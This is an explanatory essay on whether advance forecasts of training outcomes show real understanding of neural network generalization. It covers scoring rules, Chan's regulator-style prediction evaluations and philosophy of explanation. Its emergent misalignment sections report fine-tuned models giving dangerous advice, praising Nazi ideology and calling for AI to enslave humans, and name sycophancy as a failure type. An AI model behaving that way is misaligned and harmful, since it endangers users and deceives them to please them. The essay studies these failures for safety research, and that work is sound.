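# Is predictive accuracy the right measure of how well we understand neural network generalization?

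## What is being predicted, and how forecasts are scored

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic process called training tunes on example data. Its generalization is how it behaves on inputs that were not in that data. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows, developers often learn how it generalizes only by running the finished network. Researchers disagree about what would show that they understand why networks generalize as they do. One proposal is to use a person, a formula or another AI system to forecast the result of a training run before it starts, then compare the recorded forecast with the result. On this view, a field that forecasts well across many kinds of runs has good evidence that it understands them.

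How much such a score is worth depends on what the forecaster has to predict and on how the scorer marks the answer.

### Training, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "take the tablets with a glass of", it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). In training, the loss on each word of real text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the next word is "water" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Each training step averages the loss over the next batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower that average, and makes those changes. A loss curve plots the average against the number of steps. The validation loss is the loss on text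 that developers keep out of training.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical questions whose answers contain unsafe advice, then tests it on new medical questions or on questions about do-it-yourself repairs, a subject absent from the fine-tuning data. Unsafe answers to the new medical questions show generalization to new samples of the same kind, while unsafe answers about repairs show out-of-distribution generalization, which is generalization to inputs of a different kind from the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on five models in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* and found plenty of out-of-distribution generalization. This was an instance of emergent misalignment,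 the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task.

A training outcome is any measured result of a training run, such as the final loss, the accuracy on a test, or the share of answers about repairs that are unsafe. An advance forecast is a prediction of a training outcome that the forecaster records before knowing it.

### Four things to forecast

The easiest target to predict is the rest of a loss curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 682 public training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code, and predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the planned training to the end. Some curves record rewards instead of losses. The forecaster is predicting the outcome partway through the run, when the early part of a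 smooth curve already reveals much about how it will end.

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's error on new data of the same kind and its error on the training data. A network that mislabels 1% of its training photographs and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points, while one that mislabels 40% and 41% has a gap of only one point but is much less accurate on new data. A forecaster can therefore be right about the gap and badly wrong about accuracy. Training loss alone does not determine the gap, because two networks can fit their training data equally well and perform differently on new data.

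Developers usually care more about downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, than about predicting the next word. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as predicting, from some point in training, a model's accuracy on a task a given number of steps later. According to the paper, the usual method assumes that the average validation loss is enough to predict every task, and that an S-shaped (logistic) curve turns loss into accuracy. That assumption often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, reversed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. The choice of validation text also mattered.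 On one question-answering test, models pretrained on one body of text looked better than models pretrained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers computed the validation loss on program code.

The 39% counts only tasks that closely fit one simple family of curves, so it does not show that the remaining tasks can't be forecast, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots task performance against validation loss and finds that runs with different data strategies and model sizes all fall on a single curve. However, it averages accuracy over five tests, and for tasks where small models score near chance it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Both steps probably smooth away some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues counted. For fine-tuning,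 *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that lower validation loss tends to go with higher judged quality, but the strength of this relationship varies widely. Its rank correlations run from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher quality.

Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all the words in a text, and a task may depend on only a few of them. According to *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), smaller models can beat larger ones on an exam benchmark at the same training loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries to forecast accuracy at training step 1.4 million from the first 80,000 steps. A measure tailored to the target task did this better than loss or the amount of computation. The researchers' explanation is that neither loss nor computation carries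 any information about the task.

People worried about safety care most about predicting how a model behaves out of distribution after fine-tuning, and this is the target about which loss looks least informative. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) gives the forecaster a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before any fine-tuning, the forecaster states the probability that training on the dataset will make the failure more common. The outcome counts as a "yes" only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

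*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, frames the problem as a choice among policies, or ways of behaving: when several achieve similar loss, which one does the model learn by default? A good forecast of loss does not answer this question. In the medical example, "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice about everything" fit the fine-tuning answers equally well, and they lead to different answers only on the questions about repairs.

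The experimental evidence on how often this freedom matters is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong examples of runs that fitted the data equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues varied which of the network's layers (its successive stages of computation) fine-tuning could change. When it could change only the last three layers, the rate of unsafe repair advice rose more slowly with the rate of unsafe medical advice (a slope of 0.37) than when it could change only the first three (0.63). A forecaster who knew only how well the model had learned the medical data would have missed that difference.

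### Scoring rules

For a numerical outcome, the simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result. If a forecaster predicts losses of 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6 at three points and the run produces 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, the errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the mean absolute error is about 0.07. This score is in the same units as the outcome, so 0.07 on a loss curve can't be compared with 0.07 on another scale. It also doesn't account for how hard the outcome was to predict, so an error of 0.07 may be very poor on a flat curve, which is easy to predict.

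A skill score deals with both problems by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill of 1, one that equals the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues use repeats the last observed value. They combine runs by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios. In their example, a forecaster has 0.25 times the baseline's error on one run and 1.5 times its error on another. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. Adding up the raw errors of the two runs instead would give a reduction of only 12.5%.

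A model can forecast one kind of curve well and another poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, had a skill of 0.65 on the loss curves of fine-tuning runs in this benchmark. On reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, its skill was −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value.

R² applies the same idea to squared errors. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean, so the baseline is always predicting the mean. R² measures prediction only when it is computed on data that were not used in the fit. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted straight lines relating the rate of a behaviour in the fine-tuning subject to its rate in another subject, after a standard transformation of both rates. All 14 lines in their main comparison, each fitted to all five models,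 had an R² of at least 0.9. When they fitted the lines to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. These predictions still use a rate that can be measured only after fine-tuning.

Many of the interesting questions have yes-or-no answers, and the standard score for these is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 10%.

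Take 100 fine-tuning runs, of which 10 generalize in a surprising way. A constant forecaster knows this overall rate and says 10% every time. The Brier score is

(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) ÷ 100 = 0.09

A selective forecaster gives 90% to five of the runs that do turn out surprising and about 5.3% to each of the other 95, which include the five surprising runs that the forecaster missed. The score is

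(5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.947² + 90 × 0.053²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.048

Against the constant forecaster as baseline, that is a skill of about 0.47.

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. But it gives every run the same forecast, so it would not help a developer with time to inspect five runs choose which five. A separate measure, the AUROC, shows how well forecasts distinguish surprising runs from ordinary ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen surprising run received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half.

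| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against "always 10%" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −1.78 | 0.50 |
| Always 0% | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Selective | 0.048 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The table also shows why plain accuracy misleads when events are rare. Someone who answers "no" every time is right on 90 of the 100 runs but identifies none of the ten surprising ones. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, 95 of 426 cases were positive, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Measured against "always 50%", the constant forecaster would have a skill of 0.64. With only ten surprising runs, luck also has a large effect on the score. If one of the selective forecaster's five confident picks had turned out ordinary, and there had still been ten surprising runs, the skill would have dropped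 from 0.47 to about 0.28.

A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Chen and colleagues gave the same four pieces of evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, and to a simple statistical formula fitted to past runs. The two ranked cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.785 for the language model and 0.801 for the formula, but the language model had a worse Brier score, 0.206 compared with 0.134. A constant forecast of 22%, the actual share of positive cases, would have beaten the language model with a score of about 0.173, although no forecaster could have known that share exactly in advance.

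### What is in dispute

None of these scores depends on how the forecaster arrived at the answer. The selective forecaster earns the same 0.47 whether the five picks came from a theory of fine-tuning or from looking up similar runs in an archive. The first question in the dispute is therefore whether forecasting training outcomes shows understanding or only a good knowledge of patterns in past runs. The second is whether a forecasting benchmark would remain a good measure once researchers and companies were competing to do well on it. The last is whether the field should aim for something else, either a mechanistic explanation of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour or a formal theory that derives training outcomes from stated assumptions. Researchers in the programme known as learning mechanics hope to develop such a theory.

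## The argument for judging understanding by advance forecasts

The case for scoring forecasts has three premises:

1. Someone who understands how networks generalize can say what an untried training run will produce.
2. Nobody can adjust an advance forecast to fit the result.
3. Scores put rival accounts of generalization on a common scale.

The conclusion is that forecasting accuracy measures understanding. All three premises are plausible, but each needs qualifying. Emergent misalignment is a good test case for the second premise, because the researchers who discovered it asked other people to predict it before publishing.

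### From understanding to forecasts

The first premise is close to the ordinary meaning of "understand". If a researcher claims to know why fine-tuning on unsafe medical advice makes a model give unsafe advice about repairs, we can reasonably ask what fine-tuning on bad legal advice would do. If they have no idea, they probably don't know why the medical result happened either.

Understanding doesn't always bring accurate forecasts, though. Seismologists know why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next one will strike. The outcome of training can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models (anyone can download their parameters) on insecure code, using two seeds for each. In three of the 12, broad misalignment appeared with one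 seed but not with the other. Someone who understood those three models as well as anyone could might still have forecast a 50% chance of broad misalignment for each run, and so received the same Brier score as someone who knew nothing and guessed 50%.

One reply is to forecast something less noisy, such as the average misalignment rate over many seeds, and to score forecasters on many different runs. A forecaster who knows which runs have even odds and which are nearly certain will score better than one who always predicts 50%.

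A more serious gap between this premise and the conclusion is that something other than understanding might also produce accurate forecasts. If understanding leads to accurate forecasts, as the premise holds, a bad score counts against a claim to understand, but a good score doesn't establish the claim. Del Giudice (2024) describes a "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy", in which researchers use a statistical model built for prediction as an explanation. Such models are often deliberately biased and unrealistic to help prevent overfitting (fitting the accidents of the data along with the real pattern). Others are too complex to interpret. A defender of forecasting can respond by demanding accuracy across many different kinds of training, since a shortcut that works for one kind will often fail for another. Success would then be better evidence of understanding, though still not proof.

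### Prediction and accommodation

In philosophy of science, accommodation means fitting an account to results that are already known. The second premise depends on accommodation being weaker evidence than prediction, and philosophers disagree about whether it is and, if so, why.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference through overfitting. As an invented example, suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on one, two, three and four thousand examples of bad advice, and finds that 12%, 18%, 33% and 38% of its answers on other subjects are unsafe. The true relationship is ten percentage points per thousand examples, and the rest is measurement noise. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four results exactly, while the best straight line misses them by between 0.7 and 3.1 points. But for five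 thousand examples, the cubic curve predicts 14% and the line predicts 48.5%, when the true rate is 50%. Judging by fit to the known results would favor the cubic curve, and testing a single forecast would reveal the mistake.

On this view, when a theory accurately predicts data its author did not use, that is evidence that the author balanced fit against simplicity. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is defective only when the people using it fail to guard against overfitting. This weakens the second premise, because a researcher who sets some results aside, fits the account to the rest and then checks it against the ones set aside has guarded against overfitting without forecasting future results. According to Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, the early literature commonly defined prediction by time. Other philosophers ask only whether the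 theorist used the data to construct the hypothesis. One obvious point in favour of accommodation is that a theorist who has seen every result has more data. The straight line above, for example, would be more reliable with a fifth measurement.

Many accounts of generalization are verbal. Nobody can count the adjustable parts in an explanation like "the model took on a malicious character", and researchers can't hold out results they have already read about. For such accounts, forecasts made before the results are known may be the only practical guard against overfitting.

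A record also means that readers don't have to take the researcher's word for what was predicted. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who claims to have predicted a result they already had. It quotes the philosopher Gardner, who compares this lie to fabricating data. The review points out that the lie seems to affect the evidence itself, which makes sense only if accommodating a known result supports a theory less than predicting a new one does.

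Recording a forecast prevents only one kind of adjustment. Once the result is in, the forecaster can still reinterpret a vague forecast, and researchers can still choose how to measure the outcome. Both problems arose with emergent misalignment.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the answer is code that contains a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

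The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology, called for AI to enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1.

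Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the researchers trained the model on secure code. In another, they used the original insecure code, but had the user ask for it, for example for educational purposes. In the third, they trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreaking. None produced similar misalignment. Since the insecure code had no such effect when the user asked for it, the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal.

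### The survey

Before publishing, the team asked other people to predict the result, without telling them that it already had a surprising one. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the survey about sixteen months after the paper first appeared, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (dated by Qureshi, 2026). The respondents did not expect the result, and Evans said he knew of no earlier theory or argument that would have led anyone to it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, which normally means that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting answers.

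The respondents didn't know the outcome, so they could not fit their answers to it. Otherwise, the survey is weak evidence. Evans called it "a little survey", and his description doesn't include the number of respondents, the wording or any probabilities, so the forecasts can't be scored from it. The researchers' surprise at the result also gave them a reason to ask about it in particular. Forecasters will look worse in a survey about a finding picked for being surprising than in one about a random sample of experiments.

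It was also a single event, so it can show that a community didn't see something coming, but not how well that community forecasts in general. If every respondent had said 10%, they would look terrible on this question alone. But if they had also said 10% about nine other strange possibilities, none of which happened, they would be perfectly calibrated.

### Hindsight and vague forecasts

The survey is still better evidence than what people said later, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. The referees' reports on the paper, which *Nature* published as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, show how hard it is to settle afterwards whether a result was surprising. One referee called the step from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another at first accepted that the observation seemed novel,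 but wrote in the second round that it "isn't surprising", because earlier work had traced refusals in language models to a single direction in their internal activity. The authors replied that refusing harmful requests and giving harmful answers to harmless questions are different behaviours.

Nobody seems to have predicted the result from the earlier work, although the second referee may have been right that this work made it foreseeable. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour.

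Some people on forums used by alignment researchers disagreed. One commenter said he would have predicted results like emergent misalignment five years earlier. He argued that current training methods will generalize in all sorts of strange ways, and that the only safe prediction is that developers won't get what they wanted. They might instead get, for example, a model that cares about some obscure moral principle. Others replied that the details were unexpected, because the models behaved like cartoon villains and many people had expected misaligned AI to be alien and hard to understand.

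The two sides mean different kinds of forecasts. Many different results would make "something strange will happen" true, and that forecast doesn't identify which datasets will cause trouble. Betley and colleagues tested four datasets, which contained insecure code, secure code, insecure code that the user requested, and jailbreaking data. Only the first produced the broad misalignment they reported. A person who expects strange results everywhere and gives each dataset an 80% chance of producing it gets a Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better. A person who gives each a 25% chance gets 0.19. A person with a specific and correct account, who gives the insecure code a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, gets 0.03.

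The commenter never gave 80%, or any other probability, for this outcome. He claimed that nobody can predict how training will misgeneralize. If he is right, forecasters should do little better than a simple baseline whenever the training is of a new kind. A forecasting benchmark could test this and show that he was wrong, which is a reason to have one.

### Agreeing on what happened

People can score a forecast only if they agree on the outcome, and for emergent misalignment they often don't. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On 48 other questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that selection explains the difference. Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to reply in the form of code, a format closer to the fine-tuning data.

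The disagreement is sharpest for open models. The critical referee complained that, outside GPT-4o, rates on the 48 questions were around 3% or less. The authors answered with higher figures for GPT-4.1 and for other fine-tuning data, and added that the exact size of the effect was not that important. That is reasonable when the aim is to show that a phenomenon exists, but scoring a forecast often depends entirely on the size.

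Schreiber and Goldstein used stricter methods. They wrote 240 incomplete sentences, had each model finish each one three times, and counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect. Of the 12 open models, only two showed it with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. According to the paper's table, seven never showed it, although the text gives the number as six.

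Other researchers find the effect easily, usually with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from other subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. Differences in the data probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Evans said that weaker models tend to react much less to insecure code but become misaligned after training on other narrow kinds of bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand why a hidden security flaw is bad.

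Small features of the data can also change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in an open model with 14 billion parameters, using risky financial advice. Training the model on 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to repair it, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the researchers could misalign the repaired model again. A forecast that 40 safe examples would repair the model would have been right in the first version of the experiment but probably wrong in the second.

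The question "will this open model become misaligned?" can be scored only if it specifies the fine-tuning data, the test questions, the judge, the comparison model and the threshold. Researchers can disagree even about the wording of the judge's instructions, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* compares results under the original instructions and an adjusted version. Chen and colleagues' forecasting test shows that researchers can settle such details beforehand. The model answers 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning, and a statistical test compares the two rates question by question, so that a few extreme questions can't produce a "yes" on their own. But the forecast is then about multiple-choice answers, which may not match how the model behaves in conversation.

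### Comparing rival accounts

The third premise is easier to defend when both sides agree on the outcome to be predicted. The critical referee held, roughly, that the insecure code had undone the model's training to refuse. Many researchers now think that fine-tuning brings out a malicious persona. If the referee is right, a jailbroken model should misbehave on harmless questions about as much as the insecure-code model does, whereas it should misbehave less if the persona explanation is right. Betley and colleagues found that it misbehaved less, which favours the persona explanation. A critic on a forum objected that the two rates were almost the same on the 48 questions fixed in advance, at 5.2% for the jailbroken model and 5.7% for the insecure-code model. If so, which explanation the evidence favours depends on which questions count, and neither side had specified those beforehand.

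Rival accounts also imply different forecasts for training runs that nobody has tried. Betley and colleagues tracked an open model with 32 billion parameters through fine-tuning and concluded that stopping early would probably not prevent misalignment, because misalignment was too closely tied to learning the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, the models had gained 93% of their coding skill before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the skill. Recording both forecasts before the next model is fine-tuned would be a fairer comparison than arguing over runs that both sides have already seen.

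However, a score measures how well a forecaster predicts, which depends on more than the theory they hold. Two people who accept the persona explanation could give different probabilities for the same run, because they can't tell from the explanation how strong the effect will be in a given model. The one who has read more papers might do better for that reason alone. One remedy is to give everyone the same background information and include forecasters who have that information but no theory. If the people with a theory do no better, the theory isn't contributing much to their forecasts.

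### Chan's prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan turns the argument into a procedure that a regulator or an AI company could use. He starts from model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A model in public use will meet far more situations than anyone can test, so it matters whether its developer understands how the test results carry over to the rest. Chan would check this by asking the developer to predict the results of further tests. These forecasts are about how an existing model will behave, not what training will produce, but the reasoning is the same.

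In his example, a developer applies for permission to release a high-risk model and submits its evaluations. The regulator uses them to build new tests that cover the same category of task with a wider variety of inputs. It describes these tests in detail to the developer, who is kept in a monitored setting and can't run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the model's results. A developer who scores close to 50% probably has a poor understanding of how the model generalizes, and the regulator might demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

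The 50% mark is a fair standard only if the model succeeds on about half of the tests. Otherwise, a developer could beat it by always predicting the more common result. Chan also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer's predictions with those of an independent group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. He would take the direction of errors into account, since underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it. But a regulator that punishes only underestimates gives developers a reason to exaggerate, so he proposes judging the reasoning behind the predictions too. Other safeguards would limit what the developer knows and can do.

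Chan is not sure that any of this is worthwhile, because a developer who doubts its test results could run more tests. If those also look safe, the developer may be justified in trusting the model, even if some individual results were surprising. This objection is strong where tests are easy to run and resemble real use. It is weaker where tests don't resemble real use, because someone then has to judge how far the results extend, and a record of past predictions is evidence about that person's judgement.

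He also worries that accuracy may vary too little between forecasters or between models. If everyone predicts badly, that is worth learning once, but repeating the exercise for each developer adds little. Small differences would also be hard to detect. If one developer is right 70% of the time and another 75%, and their errors are independent, each would need to answer roughly 640 questions for the five-point gap to be twice its standard error. Fewer would be enough if both answered the same questions about the same model, but developers with different models can't do that.

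Companies could find out how much the accuracy of predictions varies without waiting for a regulator. Chan points out that they already run evaluations on their own models, so their staff could write down predictions before each one and vary the time and information allowed for making them.

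## What understanding requires beyond accurate prediction

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what understanding requires beyond accurate prediction. Three cases help to compare their answers. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm. Ptolemy's model of astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet travel on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle. Astronomers used this model to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the protein folds.

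### Explanation as potential prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the account most favourable to forecasting in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They held that an explanation is a deductive argument from general laws and particular circumstances to a description of the event. The premises must be true and testable, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The laws of heat expansion and the fact that the glass warms first together imply this. Hempel and Oppenheim held that a prediction has the same form, except that people construct the argument before they know about the event rather than after.

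Hempel later split this claim in two in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known its premises in time, but he thought it was open to question whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The half Hempel defended is close to the premise that someone who understands generalization can forecast it. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by an earlier syphilis infection. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor would have predicted that this patient wouldn't. Hempel answered that the infection alone doesn't explain the disease, or else buying a ticket would explain winning a lottery. Similarly, only some people develop skin cancer after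 strong ultraviolet radiation, so he argued that a full explanation of a patient's cancer must include that patient's sensitivity to radiation. Often the only evidence of sensitivity is the cancer itself. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" and did not think this made them circular. With an independent test for sensitivity, the same explanation would have allowed a prediction.

Some explanations of fine-tuning results may be self-evidencing too. Suppose a model becomes misaligned with one random seed but not another, and a researcher says the first seed put the model closer to a misaligned solution. That may be true, but if the misalignment is the only evidence for it, the explanation won't help anyone forecast the next run until someone finds a way to measure closeness beforehand.

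The half of Hempel's thesis that he doubted, that every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation, matters more for a forecasting benchmark. His example was Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor can use them to predict a fever, but they don't explain it. Hempel did not consider this decisive, because "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" may not be a true law. Perhaps injecting a little of the virus into the cheek would produce the spots without the full disease. The same defence could be made for a falling barometer that predicts a storm, since someone could lower the air pressure around the instrument without causing a storm. But the defence is weak, because adding "as long as nobody interferes with the instrument" would make the generalization more reliable without making the barometer explain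 the storm.

Scriven and Israel Scheffler also pointed out that some predictions use no laws at all. A list of past coin tosses is a good basis for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain the result. An archive of past training runs is the same kind of list. Hempel replied that, on some theories of statistics, such a prediction assumes that the old and new cases come from one random process with stable properties, and that this assumption is itself a statistical law. If so, "most runs like this one end this way" would be an explanation of sorts, though it wouldn't satisfy many people who asked why a run ended as it did.

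The other two cases also count against the idea that prediction is enough for understanding. Astronomers could deduce planetary positions from the epicycle model, but the model's premises were false. AlphaFold computes a protein's structure but doesn't give biologists laws from which they could deduce it.

### What would have happened otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's account, on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. To explain why E has a certain value, a scientist needs the actual value of C and a true generalization, E = f(C). The generalization must also give the right value of E for at least some other values of C that an intervention could produce. An explanation therefore lets a scientist answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different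 questions". For example, a physicist who uses Coulomb's law to explain the electric field around a straight charged wire can also work out what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop. The wire's colour is irrelevant to the explanation because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to illustrate the strict conditions an intervention must meet. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather. If an experimenter sets the dial with a randomizing device, the reading no longer correlates with storms. But if the experimenter sets the dial to match the air pressure, the correlation remains, even though the dial still has no effect on the weather. The intervention must also not affect the outcome by another route, as happens when patients recover because of a placebo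 effect rather than the drug they took.

A forecaster's accuracy can fall sharply when someone intervenes, even if the forecaster's record on ordinary days gives no sign that it will. Suppose that air pressure is low on 20% of days, that storms follow on 70% of those days and 5% of the others, and that the barometer always shows the pressure correctly. A forecaster who says 70% when the reading is low and 5% when it is high gets a Brier score of 0.080. Always giving the overall rate, 18%, would get 0.148, so the forecaster's skill is 0.46. Now suppose someone sets the dial each day by tossing a coin. Storms come on 18% of days whatever the dial shows, and the same forecasting rule gets a Brier score of 0.291, for a skill of −0.97.

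On Woodward's account, epicycles explain planetary motion poorly because the model doesn't include the Sun's mass, so an astronomer can't use it to work out how a planet would move if the Sun were heavier. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* claims that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy's model, and that the real gain was a single law that covered orbits, falling apples and tides. Newton's law did cover more, although the essay leaves out Kepler, whose elliptical orbits had already made planetary tables much more accurate.

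The essay also describes a modern version of the epicycle. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tens of millions of simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to output the gravitational forces, the results were nonsense. The law of gravity they implied changed with the subset of data the researchers examined. The test is somewhat indirect, since a network could contain information about forces that this fine-tuning failed to bring out, but it clearly shows that accurate predictions of positions don't guarantee accurate predictions of forces.

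AlphaFold is harder to classify. A biologist can change one amino acid in the sequence and run the network again, so it can be used to answer some what-if questions, if its predictions hold up for altered sequences. But it doesn't take temperature or acidity as inputs, so it can't be used to find out at what temperature or acidity a protein would unfold. AlphaFold also compares the sequence with those of related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution tend to be close together in the folded structure. The related sequences are evidence about the structure, as a barometer reading is evidence about a storm, so leaving some of them out might change the prediction without affecting the protein.

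### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible, in their context, if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively without doing exact calculations (described in Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*). For example, with a simple model of a cell in the visual system that responds to light in one region, a scientist can see that more light there means a stronger response before putting in any numbers. Understanding a phenomenon takes more than an intelligible theory. On de Regt's definition, scientists must also have an explanation of the phenomenon that is based on such a theory, fits the evidence and is consistent (quoted in Beisbart, *Digging deeper with deep learning?*).

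The barometer rule is very easy to grasp, but it fails de Regt's definition because it isn't an explanation. AlphaFold fails because a biologist has to run the network to learn even roughly what it will predict. Epicycles meet the definition surprisingly well. An astronomer can picture a planet on its small circle, see that it will sometimes appear to move backwards, and see how a bigger epicycle would change that motion. De Regt requires an explanation to fit the evidence, not to be true, so Ptolemaic astronomers seem to have understood planetary motion to some extent, at least until better observations exposed the model's errors. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept conclusions like this.

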